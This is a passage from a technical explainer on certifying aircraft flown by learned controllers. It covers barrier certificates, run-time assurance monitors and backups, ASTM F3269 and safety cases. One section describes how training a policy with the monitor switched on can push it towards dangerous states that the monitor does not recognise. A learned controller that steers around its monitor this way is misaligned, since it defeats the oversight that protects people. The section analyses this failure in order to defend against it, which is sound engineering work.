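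The systems are also much simpler than the real ones. The turning system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, and each of its 40 networks covers 53,792 grid points. A comparable part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion. AI pilots face a larger obstacle: nobody has a table of correct moves for a dogfight, so engineers have nothing to check the network against. Even perfect agreement with a table would not show that the table keeps the aircraft safe.

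### Reachable sets and barrier certificates

A closed-loop proof needs a model of the aircraft but not a table of correct answers. Reachability analysis usually works forwards from a set of possible states. It bounds the commands the network could give in those states, calculates a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach next, and repeats the process from there. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the aircraft is safe for the period of flight the calculation covers.

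Suppose the faulty network's command directly sets the vertical speed, in thousands of feet per minute. An aircraft that starts between 200 and 400 feet above the floor receives a command between 0.3 and 1.1. If it holds that command for six seconds, it ends up between 230 and 510 feet. In more complicated problems, each step makes the computed set of possible states somewhat larger than the true one, and the set can eventually grow so large that it includes collisions that could never happen.

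A barrier certificate avoids following the aircraft step by step. It is a function B that gives each state x a number. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use three conditions:

B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state

B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state

∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0

In the third condition, f(x) describes how the state changes without any command, and g(x)u adds the effect of the command u. The first term is therefore the rate at which B changes as the aircraft moves. The function α increases with B and is zero when B is zero. B may fall while it is large, but it can't fall below zero, so the aircraft never enters an unsafe state.

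If every flight starts at least 200 feet above the floor, B(x) = x − 0.125 is such a certificate for the faulty two-neuron network. B is positive at every starting height and negative below the floor. When B is zero or more, the aircraft is at least 125 feet above the floor, where the network never commands a descent, so the third condition also holds. The network violates the open-loop requirement near the floor, but in this model the aircraft never gets that low.

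That conclusion depends on a perfect altimeter and still air. If the altimeter can read 50 feet low, the height below which the aircraft sinks rises from 125 feet to 175. A downdraught of 300 feet per minute would raise it to 200 feet, and the two together would raise it to 250. An aircraft that starts at 200 feet could then sink through the floor. Engineers can include altimeter errors and downdraughts in the proof, along with any other disturbances they think of, but each one shrinks the region they can prove safe.

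The barrier-function tests on the X-62A in September 2024 showed a small model error. The aircraft model in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* ignored wind, treated the jet as a point and predicted that its g-force would never overshoot the command. Limiting the command to 4 g should therefore have kept the jet within 4 g. In flight, the measured g-force briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The overshoot did no harm, but a proof based on that model would have ruled it out.

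The other barrier to these proofs is the number of dimensions in the system. One way to check a certificate is to test it on a grid fine enough that nothing important can change between points. With 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional system takes 10,000 checks and a six-dimensional system takes a trillion. A rigid aircraft has 12 dimensions, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, so it would take 10²⁴ checks. Better methods need far fewer, but the control tasks in the 2026 competition's certificate benchmark had only two to six dimensions.

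Henzinger and colleagues reduce the work by checking the certificate during flight. An aircraft visits only a tiny fraction of its possible states, so a monitor calculates which states the aircraft could reach in the next few seconds and verifies the certificate only for those. If the check fails, the monitor issues a warning and can hand control to a backup.

The monitor must warn early enough for the backup to recover the aircraft. If the monitor observes the aircraft every ε seconds and the backup needs h seconds to recover it, each check must look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. With ten observations a second and a three-second recovery, the monitor has 0.1 seconds to verify the next 3.2 seconds of flight. The method worked in a simulated satellite rendezvous. It doesn't need access to the controller, but it needs reliable limits on how the vehicle can move, and it may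 warn about states the vehicle would never have reached.

### Using AI to find a controller that engineers can prove

Engineers can also keep the neural network out of the aircraft by using AI to help design a simple controller. Only the controller and its proof leave the design stage. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* on three spacecraft problems: docking, pursuing a moving target and controlling attitude.

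In the docking problem, four numbers z describe the spacecraft's position and velocity relative to its target. The controller is u = Kz, where K holds eight adjustable numbers. Its certificate is a function V(z) = zᵀPz, which measures how far the spacecraft is from being docked. A program then uses exact fractions to check two main conditions:

V(z after one second) ≤ ρ · V(z), with ρ below 1

every state with V(z) ≤ c obeys the speed limit

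The first condition makes V shrink every second, so a spacecraft that starts in the region V ≤ c never leaves it and never breaks the speed limit. In one typical design, ρ was 0.772, so after 38 seconds V is at most about 1/19,000 of its starting value, which is small enough to guarantee docking within 2 centimetres.

A language model or a conventional search proposes K and P together. Each check takes milliseconds, and the search builds on the designs that pass. For the best designs, the team also generated proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

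Checking for certificates during the search yielded far more provable controllers than checking afterward. The team tested this using random changes instead of a language model, and ranked designs by their simulated performance. When the search reserved half its places for designs with a valid certificate, 515 of 10,120 new designs had one. In a second search without reserved places, none did. The team then looked for new certificates for 9,399 controllers from the second search and found only two. Selecting for simulated performance had led that search away from designs whose properties the team could prove, though the other controllers weren't necessarily unsafe.

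The language models themselves added less. Designs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median guaranteed docking time of 38.5 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for the best standard method. A conventional optimiser that also adjusted the certificate reached 40 seconds, and the team detected no difference between it and GPT-6 Astra. In attitude control, a law engineers tuned by hand had a larger proven region than the typical result from any of the searches.

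The pursuit problem is the most interesting for air combat because its theorem covers every manoeuvre that a target with limited thrust could make, whereas a simulator can only sample an opponent's choices. But the theorem assumes simple linear motion, which a fighter near a stall doesn't follow, and it places no limit on the pursuer's thrust.

The pursuit designs were also sensitive to how the thrusters were modeled. When the team switched to more accurate equations for thrusters that hold each command for a full second, all 24 docking and pursuit designs that it rechecked kept a valid certificate. But for the six pursuit designs with the tightest guarantees, the guaranteed capture distance grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7, so their guarantees were no longer tighter than the others'. The docking designs could withstand measurement errors of only 2.5% to 4.8% of the docking tolerance.

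### Rerunning a proof after a software change

A proof about one set of weights doesn't carry over to a retrained network. But engineers can run the verification again, and for small systems this costs far less than repeating a flight programme.

| What engineers check again | Known cost |
|---|---|
| 186 ACAS Xu requirements, at the 2026 contest's limits | Up to 6 hours |
| Bak and Tran's closed-loop proof for fast aircraft | 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors |
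| Christensen and colleagues' networks for climbs and descents | 269 hours of training, then perhaps half an hour to check every grid point |
| One of Jain and colleagues' docking controllers | Milliseconds |

The half-hour estimate is based on the software's published speed of 46 microseconds per query. A team that retrains its controller every day could rerun any of these checks overnight, except the one that requires 269 hours of training. By comparison, showing that the takeover rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 flights without a takeover for every new version.

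Rerunning the proof on a new network may time out or fail, even if that network flies better on average. A failure is still useful when the tool returns a specific input for which the network violates a requirement, because engineers can add that input to the next round of training. Writing the requirements and building the aircraft model usually take much longer than the computation, but engineers can reuse the requirements and the model for later versions.

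Some changes also undermine a proof without altering the network's weights. If new interface code supplies airspeed in the wrong units, every theorem about the network remains true, but the aircraft is no longer safe. If engineers hang a heavy pod under the wing, open-loop properties still hold, but closed-loop proofs need a new aircraft model, and test flights are the way to check it.

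## Limiting an untrusted controller in flight

Engineers can also add simpler software that monitors an unproved learned controller and switches to a backup before the controller does harm, an approach called run-time assurance. Most of the evidence then has to cover the monitor and the backup, which can stay the same for years, instead of a network that may change every day. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, at least until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

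Aircraft designers have used the idea with conventional software. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller that performs well over a wide range of conditions. It also runs a second controller, based on the control laws of the 747, which keeps the aircraft within the flight envelope of that older, simpler design.

### When the backup takes over

A typical system repeats these steps many times a second:

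1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's state and simulates what would happen if the backup took over.
3. If the simulated recovery stays within every limit, the proposed command goes through.
4. If it doesn't, the backup takes control.

*Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) gives the switching condition as a formula. In slightly simpler notation, it is

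command = learned command, if φ(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T

command = backup command, otherwise

Here x(t) is the predicted state t seconds after the backup takes over, φ is the distance to the limit, such as the height above an altitude floor, and T is how many seconds ahead the monitor predicts. The prediction should end in a state the backup can keep safe indefinitely, such as level flight, because an aircraft that is safe for T seconds could still hit the ground a second later. A stricter version starts the prediction from the state the aircraft would reach after one more command from the learned controller.

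Suppose a jet is descending at 300 feet per second. The backup needs half a second to respond and then accelerates the jet upwards at 3 g. The jet loses 150 feet during the delay and another 466 feet during the pull-up, so the backup has to take over at least 616 feet above the floor. At 600 feet above the floor, the jet hasn't broken any limit, but the backup can no longer stop the descent in time. The monitor therefore has to predict how much altitude the recovery will take as well as check the current altitude.

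The backup controller doesn't have to perform the mission well, which usually makes it easier to design, as *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. It also doesn't have to find a new safe path every time, because the aircraft can fly the last path that the monitor approved, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. A neural network could therefore propose the recovery paths, as long as a trusted monitor checks each one.

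### Late and needless takeovers

The prediction of 616 feet won't be exact, so engineers add a margin. Suppose the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 feet, and the learned controller keeps diving until the monitor acts. With no margin, half the takeovers would come too late. A margin of 100 feet would cut that to 2.3%, and 155 feet to 0.1%.

A larger margin also causes needless takeovers. A controller that always starts its own pull-up at 700 feet would never trigger a monitor with a 50-foot margin, which acts at 666 feet. With a margin of 155 feet, the monitor would act at 771 feet and interrupt every dive.

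Engineers can make the interruption less disruptive by changing how the monitor intervenes. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three approaches. A switching system substitutes a planned safety manoeuvre and hands control back when the danger has passed. A latched system keeps the backup in control for longer, until the aircraft meets set criteria. A filtering system makes small changes to the command, for example by choosing the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed.

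Guardrails, the safety filter from the X-62A tests, blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin along the predicted backup path, and β sets how quickly the backup's share grows as that margin shrinks. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If engineers chose β so that the backup had a 50% share at a margin of 500 feet, it would have 25% at 1,000 feet and about 6% at 2,000 feet.

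*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports flights in which the backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. The filter kept the jet above its altitude floor but began to intervene relatively far above it. When the pilot kept pushing towards a limit, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The team could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose to preserve the pilot's authority.

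*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* replaced the human pilot with a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The researchers designed their filter for a simple aircraft model and tuned its parameters to prevent violations in the more detailed simulation.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The main industry standard for this method is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it for uncrewed aircraft, although parts may also suit crewed ones. It calls the untrusted software the "complex function" and surrounds it with four trusted components: an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor, a recovery function and a switch.

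The aircraft's safety assessment determines how rigorously developers must build the trusted components. If a bad command could destroy an airliner, the monitor and backup could need the full level A process, which the network can't readily meet. That process is more practical for a pull-up manoeuvre written in a few hundred lines of code than for a network with tens of thousands of weights.

The standard uses two boundaries. The outer one, the "predefined bounds", is the limit that the aircraft must never cross. The inner one is the threshold at which the backup takes over. In the diving example, the floor is the outer boundary and, with the larger margin, the threshold at that rate of descent is 771 feet. The backup may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold and return control to the network, or keep control and hold the aircraft safely between the two boundaries. If the aircraft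 crosses the outer boundary, the run-time assurance system has failed, whatever the network did.

Designers also have to work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which the monitor can detect the danger and a backup can recover from it. If the monitor works only over mapped terrain and the pull-up works only above 200 knots, the system covers only flight that meets both conditions, and the standard forbids relying on it anywhere else. Designers must then measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

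The standard recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing "chattering", or rapid switching back and forth. It warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. Its requirements do not specify a miss rate for the monitor or a number of tests, so the applicant and the regulator have to agree on both.

The 2021 revision makes the untrusted software easier to update after certification and aims to keep changes to the approval to a minimum. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who described the reasoning behind it, include engineers from Boeing and the FAA. The FAA's participation suggests the regulator is interested, but it isn't an approval.

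### The X-62A's layers of protection

The X-62A used this approach with a human as the final backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe its protections in their plan for a hypothetical test of a neural network flying in formation. The jet's simulation system confines experiments to part of the F-16's flight envelope, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover the aircraft if an experiment crosses a boundary. In the hypothetical test, a safety trip would turn off both the network and the experimental run-time assurance system around it, and restore the F-16's normal handling. The trips would therefore serve as a second monitor.

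Edwards Air Force Base says machine learning was historically prohibited in flight because of high risk and a lack of independent control. The safety pilot's separate switch addresses the lack of independent control. Calspan, which supplied the simulation system, wrote that the aircraft's unmodified safety systems are the "ultimate risk mitigator" for AI tests.

These layers let the team fly a new agent within hours of an update. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credited the design of the safety trips for this speed. The trips respond to what the aircraft is doing, so they work the same way whichever agent is flying. As long as an update didn't change the trips or the pilot's switch, the team didn't need a new safety argument for each agent's behaviour. According to Aerospace America, engineers often changed the software overnight and uploaded it while the jet was taxiing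 or already airborne.

The public accounts describe the trips as keeping the jet within a safe flight envelope but don't mention its distance from other aircraft. In the dogfights, the main protection against a collision may therefore have been the separation rules and the pilots in both jets.

A clean record also provides little evidence about protections that nobody needed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the pilots never had to take control in the 21 flights before the dogfights. If so, those flights were encouraging about the agents but didn't test how well a pilot could take over and rescue the jet.

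Teams can test a monitor without letting it act. In Have Raider, an earlier project on the same jet, an automatic air-collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions. With little risk, teams can use such recordings to find when a monitor would take over needlessly, but they can't check whether its recovery works.

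### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the best operational record of any run-time assurance system, though it uses no machine learning. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, and the controller it overrides is the human pilot. Auto GCAS compares the jet's position and velocity with a digital terrain map (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the jet upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot when the jet is no longer heading for nearby terrain.

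Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. Two of them had passed out under high g-forces over a test range in Nevada, according to Popular Science. The system engaged at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

Those saves are strong evidence that a simple automatic backup can work in service, but they don't establish its miss rate, because a list of saves excludes the failures. Even if the system had faced 12 emergencies and handled them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 22%.

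The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. That would prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths, but the system would still miss 1 case in 50. This may be good enough for a pilot who rarely needs rescuing, but not for a learned controller that needs rescuing every week.

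### NASA's F-15 and limits on a network's commands

The neural networks that NASA flew on a modified F-15 in 2006 kept learning in flight, so nobody could test their final weights beforehand. They added corrections to a conventional controller's commands to help keep a damaged aircraft controllable. Engineers used software to simulate failures such as a stuck stabilator, one of the moving surfaces at the tail.

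As Bosworth described in a NASA presentation, the learning algorithm ran on a separate processor with software in a lower safety class. The control laws ran on four redundant channels in the highest class. A limiter in that trusted system restricted the network's signals before they could affect the aircraft.

The flights were safe but gave mixed results. With the simulated stuck stabilator, the network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but pilots experienced a tendency to oscillate in roll. With a simulated loss of stability, the network improved the stability margins, but its weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred.

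Limiting the size of a network's signals works well when the network only makes small corrections. It offers less protection against an AI pilot that chooses where to fly, because a series of gentle, permitted commands can still take an aircraft into a hillside. An AI pilot needs limits on where the aircraft is heading, like those Auto GCAS imposes.

### How the burden of evidence moves

Suppose a learned controller heads for danger on 1 flight in 100, and the monitor and backup fail to save the aircraft in 1 such case in 1,000. Then

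chance of loss per flight = 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

For 90-minute flights, that is about a third of the rough loss rate used earlier for crewed fighters. Testing the layers separately takes far fewer cases than flight-testing the whole system.

| Claim to show at 95% confidence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The aircraft is lost on fewer than 1 in 100,000 flights | About 300,000 flights without a loss |
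| The controller heads for danger on fewer than 1 in 100 flights | 299 flights without a takeover by the monitor |
| The protections miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous cases | 2,995 provoked cases without a miss |

If a team shows each of the last two claims at 95% confidence, it can be only 90% confident that both are true. To be 95% confident in the combined result, it would need 368 flights and 3,688 provoked cases.

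Engineers can provoke a case by replacing the learned controller with one that deliberately dives at the floor, or by telling a pilot to try to exceed the limits, as in the Guardrails tests. Those 14 test points were the right kind of evidence, but they could rule out only miss rates above 19%. At 15 cases per flight, 3,000 cases would take 200 flights. If outcomes within a flight had a correlation of 0.2, the same information would require about 11,400 cases over 760 flights. Most of the cases would probably have to come from simulation, with real flights to check the predicted recoveries.

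This is a lot of work, but a team doesn't have to repeat it after every update. Suppose the team has shown that the protections miss 1 case in 1,000, and then loads a new agent that has never flown. Even if that agent headed for danger once per flight, the expected loss rate would be 1 in 1,000 flights. That is far too high for a fleet but might be acceptable for a few test flights over an empty range, and the safety pilot could reduce it further. An agent that headed for danger ten times per flight would raise the loss rate to about 1 in 100, so the team would still want to test each agent in simulation before flying it.

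### Why the two layers may fail together

Multiplying the two probabilities works only if 1 in 1,000 is the miss rate for the dangers that this particular controller creates. Suppose the provoked tests consisted mostly of ordinary dives, but a tenth of the learned controller's dangerous moments come when the jet is slow and upside down. If the backup fails half the time in that condition, the overall miss rate is

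0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5.1%

The loss rate would then be about 1 in 2,000 flights, roughly 50 times higher than originally calculated. The results of the 3,000 successful tests would still be correct for the dives the team chose.

A learned policy is especially likely to cause this problem because training rewards performance, which in a fight is often best near the aircraft's limits. A policy that turns as tightly as possible spends much of its time close to the takeover threshold, where the backup has the least room for error. It approaches that threshold at speeds and attitudes that a test pilot may never have tried.

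Training with the monitor switched on, which Hobbs and colleagues mention as a way to explore safely, can make this worse. If the reward ignores takeovers, the policy gets no penalty for diving too late, because the monitor always rescues it. Engineers can subtract points for each takeover, but training can then push the policy towards dangerous situations that the monitor doesn't recognise, since those carry no penalty unless the simulated aircraft crashes. Auto GCAS doesn't have this problem when it protects an unconscious F-16 pilot, because the pilot isn't being trained to avoid takeovers.

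The same error can also affect both layers. If the simulator used for training and the monitor's aircraft model both overestimate how sharply the jet can pull up, the policy will dive the jet too low and the monitor will act too late. A faulty airspeed sensor that feeds both the policy and the monitor could have the same effect.

Engineers can reduce this risk by taking some test cases from the learned controller's own behavior. They can run each new agent in simulation, record the states where it triggers the monitor, and start recoveries from those states. They can also use adaptive stress testing to search for situations where the agent and the monitor fail together. After a major retraining, the old provoked cases still show how the protections handle those situations, but the team has to check whether the new agent gets into different ones.

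### The YFQ-42A crash

The flight autonomy beneath the AI pilot can also fail. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed after its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), it crashed shortly after takeoff and was a total loss. A company spokesman told Defense One that flights had resumed on 20 May after a software fix (*General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*).

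Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, gives more detail from David Alexander, who runs the company's aircraft business. General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, but it was for long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A had a new autopilot for tight, high-g turns.

Alexander said the new autopilot had "only got like 43 flights". He said this in June, so the figure may include flights after the crash, and nobody has published an exact pre-crash count. If the figure is about right, the aircraft had made at most about 42 flights before the crash, starting in August 2025. Even 42 flights without a loss, all with the same software, would have left a 95% upper confidence bound of 6.9% on the loss rate per flight, so a crash at that point was consistent with the earlier record.

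The 700,000 sorties on the standard autopilot were weak evidence for the new one, because the software was different and the sorties, which averaged about 13 hours each, were mostly gentle flying. Because of the crash, ruling out a loss rate of 1 in 100 flights now takes 473 flights instead of 299, even if the repair works perfectly.

This matters for run-time assurance because a backup usually relies on the flight autonomy to carry out its commands. If the autopilot uses the wrong value for the aircraft's centre of gravity, a command to pull up may produce too much pitch or too little. The monitor may also use the same weight figure to predict the recovery. Trimble reports that engineers have to program the YFQ-42A's envelope protections into the new autopilot, so a fault in the autopilot could affect both normal flight and those protections.

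A team therefore needs separate evidence for the autopilot under each load the aircraft will carry, including the manoeuvres that the backup would command.

### Hazards the monitor can't see

A monitor can respond only to the data it receives. Suppose someone sets an altimeter's reference pressure wrong by one inch of mercury, so that it reads about 1,000 feet too high. Even if the monitor and backup in the diving example both worked as designed, the monitor would act only when the altimeter read 771 feet above the floor, and by then the jet would be about 230 feet below the floor.

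The input manager in ASTM's standard should catch some of these errors. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees, and checks whether independent measurements agree. For example, it could compare the altimeter's reading with the height from satellite navigation. Many aircraft also carry three or four copies of a sensor and reject a reading that disagrees with the others, which catches a single broken sensor but not an error that affects every copy.

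Some hazards don't appear in the data. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, so it can't be expected to avoid a new tower missing from the database. A collision monitor that gets another aircraft's position over a data link can't detect an aircraft without the link.

Cameras and learned perception make this harder, because the monitor may then depend on another neural network. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn that sensor noise and perception errors spread into the description of the world that later software uses. They recommend that perception software report "unknown" when it can't make a reliable judgement, so that a monitor can switch to a safe mode.

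*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, built for landing by camera. A network finds the four corners of a runway in an image and estimates its uncertainty about each. These estimates alone aren't enough, because a network can be confident but badly wrong when an image differs from its training data.

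The researchers therefore added a geometric test, adapted from a method for detecting faulty satellite signals. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, then calculates where the corners would appear from that position and orientation. It measures the gaps between the predicted and calculated corners, divides each gap by the network's uncertainty estimate, and adds up the squares. A large total means that no aircraft position and orientation fit the predicted corners well, so the software rejects the measurement.

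In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The researchers then created the same error in all 1,261 validation images, and the test clearly separated the faulty measurements from the normal ones. The result is promising, but it covers only one large, artificial error. The network's stated uncertainties were also slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

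The trade-off between late and needless takeovers applies here too. Four corners give eight coordinates, and estimating the aircraft's position and orientation takes six, leaving only two spare measurements to reveal an error. Under the method's assumptions, a threshold of 13.8 for the total would reject 1 good image in 1,000. At 30 images a second, that is a false alarm about every 33 seconds if the errors in successive images are independent. Cutting this to one false alarm in 100 two-minute approaches would require a threshold of 25.6, which would let larger errors through.

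The test is also weaker when the corner errors are correlated. If the network mistakes a parallel runway of the same size for the correct one, all four corners will still fit together, and the test will accept an aircraft position that is wrong by the distance between the runways. Detecting that error would require a separate source of position, such as satellite navigation or a radio landing beam.

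## Combining the evidence to decide on wider use

Flight tests, simulations, proofs of some of a learned controller's properties, and tests of the monitor around it each cover part of the risk. To help decide whether the aircraft is ready for its next use, safety engineers combine the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

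### A worked safety case

Suppose a team wants to make 50 flights over a closed desert range with an uncrewed jet flown by a learned controller. The failure it most needs to prevent is the jet leaving the range, because it could then come down on people. The safety case might look like this:

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The jet leaves the range on fewer than 1 flight in 10,000 | The two sub-claims, multiplied together |
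| Sub-claim about the controller | It heads for the boundary on fewer than 1 flight in 10 | 29 flights of the same version in which the monitor never had to turn the jet back |
| Sub-claim about the protections | The monitor and backup miss fewer than 1 such case in 1,000 | 2,995 provoked approaches to the boundary, mostly simulated, without a miss |
| Assumption | The monitor receives the jet's true position | Comparisons with ground radar on earlier flights |

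Over 50 flights, the claim allows at most about a 0.5% chance that the jet leaves the range.

The argument could fail if the assumption in the last row is false. If someone jams or falsifies the satellite navigation signal, the monitor may calculate that the jet is miles inside the boundary when the jet is about to cross it. The 2,995 provoked cases all used correct positions, so they don't cover this. If such an error happened on 1 flight in 1,000 and the jet left the range each time, the true rate would be more than ten times the claimed one. A reviewer who sees the assumption written down can ask for a separate protection, such as a radar operator who can shut down the engine.

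The team might also have missed an assumption altogether. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple way to include that possibility:

expected failure rate ≤ p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₂

Here p is the confidence that the claim is true, q₁ is the claimed failure rate, and q₂ is the worst plausible rate if the claim is false. Suppose the team is 95% sure of its safety case and thinks that, if the case is wrong, the jet would leave the range on at most 1 flight in 100. The expected rate is then up to about 1 in 1,700 flights, six times the claimed rate. Reducing the claimed rate to zero would only lower this to 1 in 2,000, because most of the risk comes from the 5% chance that the safety case is wrong.

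The effect is larger for stricter claims. In the paper's example, an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a billion uses, but it could fail once in 1,000 uses if that claim is wrong. The expected failure rate is then about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference calculates how much safe flights reduce this doubt. The method starts with one belief that the team can defend, then makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. In the version developed in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013), this belief is P, the probability that the software has no relevant fault. Here, a relevant fault is one that could cause the loss of the aircraft in the intended use.

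If the software does have such a fault, it loses the aircraft with some unknown probability q per flight. After n safe flights, the probability that the next m flights are also safe is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The team uses the value of q that gives the lowest result, so it doesn't have to estimate q. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that no other belief about faulty software would give a lower result.

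Suppose P is 90%, the team has made 21 safe flights, and it wants to know about the next 1,000. The worst value of q is about 1 in 250, because a much worse controller would probably have crashed already and a much better one would probably complete the next 1,000 flights safely. At that value, the software has a 92% chance of completing 21 flights safely but only a 2% chance of completing another 1,000. The table gives the guaranteed chance of completing the next 1,000 flights safely for this prior and for a weaker one.

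| Safe flights so far | 90% sure of no relevant fault | 50% sure of no relevant fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 21 | 90.9% | 53% |
| 100 | 92.7% | 60% |
| 300 | 94.9% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 97.4% | 83% |
| 3,000 | 98.9% | 92% |

Twenty-one safe flights therefore add less than one percentage point to the team's initial 90%. Safe flights add much more once their number approaches the number of future flights the team wants to predict.

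If an assessor replaces the worst case with the uniform prior for faulty software, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 flights after 21 safe ones rises from 90.9% to 99.5%. The higher figure depends on assuming that nearly all faulty software is so bad that 21 flights would have exposed it.

The method also assumes that flights are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that when an assessor doubts this, worst-case confidence in a failure limit can rise with the first safe tests, peak and then fall towards zero. One explanation is that an extremely long run of successes could mean that the tests keep repeating each other. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), safe tests can't undermine confidence in this way if the assessor gives the software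 some chance of having no faults.

A single crash would invalidate the argument, because it would prove that a relevant fault exists. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength, since engineers normally respond to such a failure by grounding the product, fixing it and making a new argument for the repaired version. General Atomics took the first two steps after the YFQ-42A crash.

### Where the 90% could come from

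Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for the prior. A company may have used the same process to build a series of similar products that appear to be fault-free. Or it may know from experience what share of faults its checks catch, and use that to estimate the chance that none remain. In both cases, the company can't be certain that its past products had no faults, only that years of use and scrutiny haven't revealed any.

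For conventional aircraft software, the prior could come from the development standard. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of a related fault. They also proposed counting the systems in service that had never failed. Both methods have weaknesses, but either would express confidence in the development process as a number that others could challenge.

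A large neural network has no comparable record. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) say that very simple systems could plausibly have a real chance of containing no faults, but that complex vehicle controls that depend on machine learning generally could not. They think a simple safety monitor in a controlled environment could have such a chance. For a learned flight controller, the 90% would therefore have to apply to the claim that the monitor and backup prevent a crash whatever the network commands. Mathematical proof and level A development could both support that claim.

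A team can instead claim that the failure rate is very low but not zero. If it is 90% sure that the software loses the aircraft on no more than 1 flight in 100,000, the chance of surviving 1,000 flights is at least 89.1% before any testing, close to the 90% that equal confidence in zero faults would give. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, that minimum drops to 33%. Flight tests can't establish the stricter limit, because ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 safe flights.

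Bishop and colleagues cite the UK's nuclear regulator as a precedent for combining the two kinds of evidence. The regulator asks for a safety argument with two "legs", one based on how well the developers built the system and the other on independent checks, including statistical testing. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies a similar combination to neural networks, collecting partial evidence from each stage of development and then strengthening it with operating experience.

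### Releasing the aircraft in stages

In a staged release, each stage limits how much the aircraft flies and whom it could hurt, and its flights provide evidence for the next stage. Bishop and colleagues turn this common practice into a calculation. They define a "confidence horizon" as the amount of future operation for which the chance of a mishap stays below a chosen limit.

With a 90% prior and a limit of 5%, the horizon is about three times the number of safe flights so far. A team with 21 safe flights could make 63 more. If those were all safe, it would have 84 safe flights and could make another 252, for a total of 336. If those were safe too, it could make about 1,000 more.

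With the stages, a serious fault will probably appear while only a few aircraft are flying over empty land, and the team can stop at that stage. The stages don't remove the initial doubt, because before the first flight the guaranteed chance of getting through all of them is still 90%.

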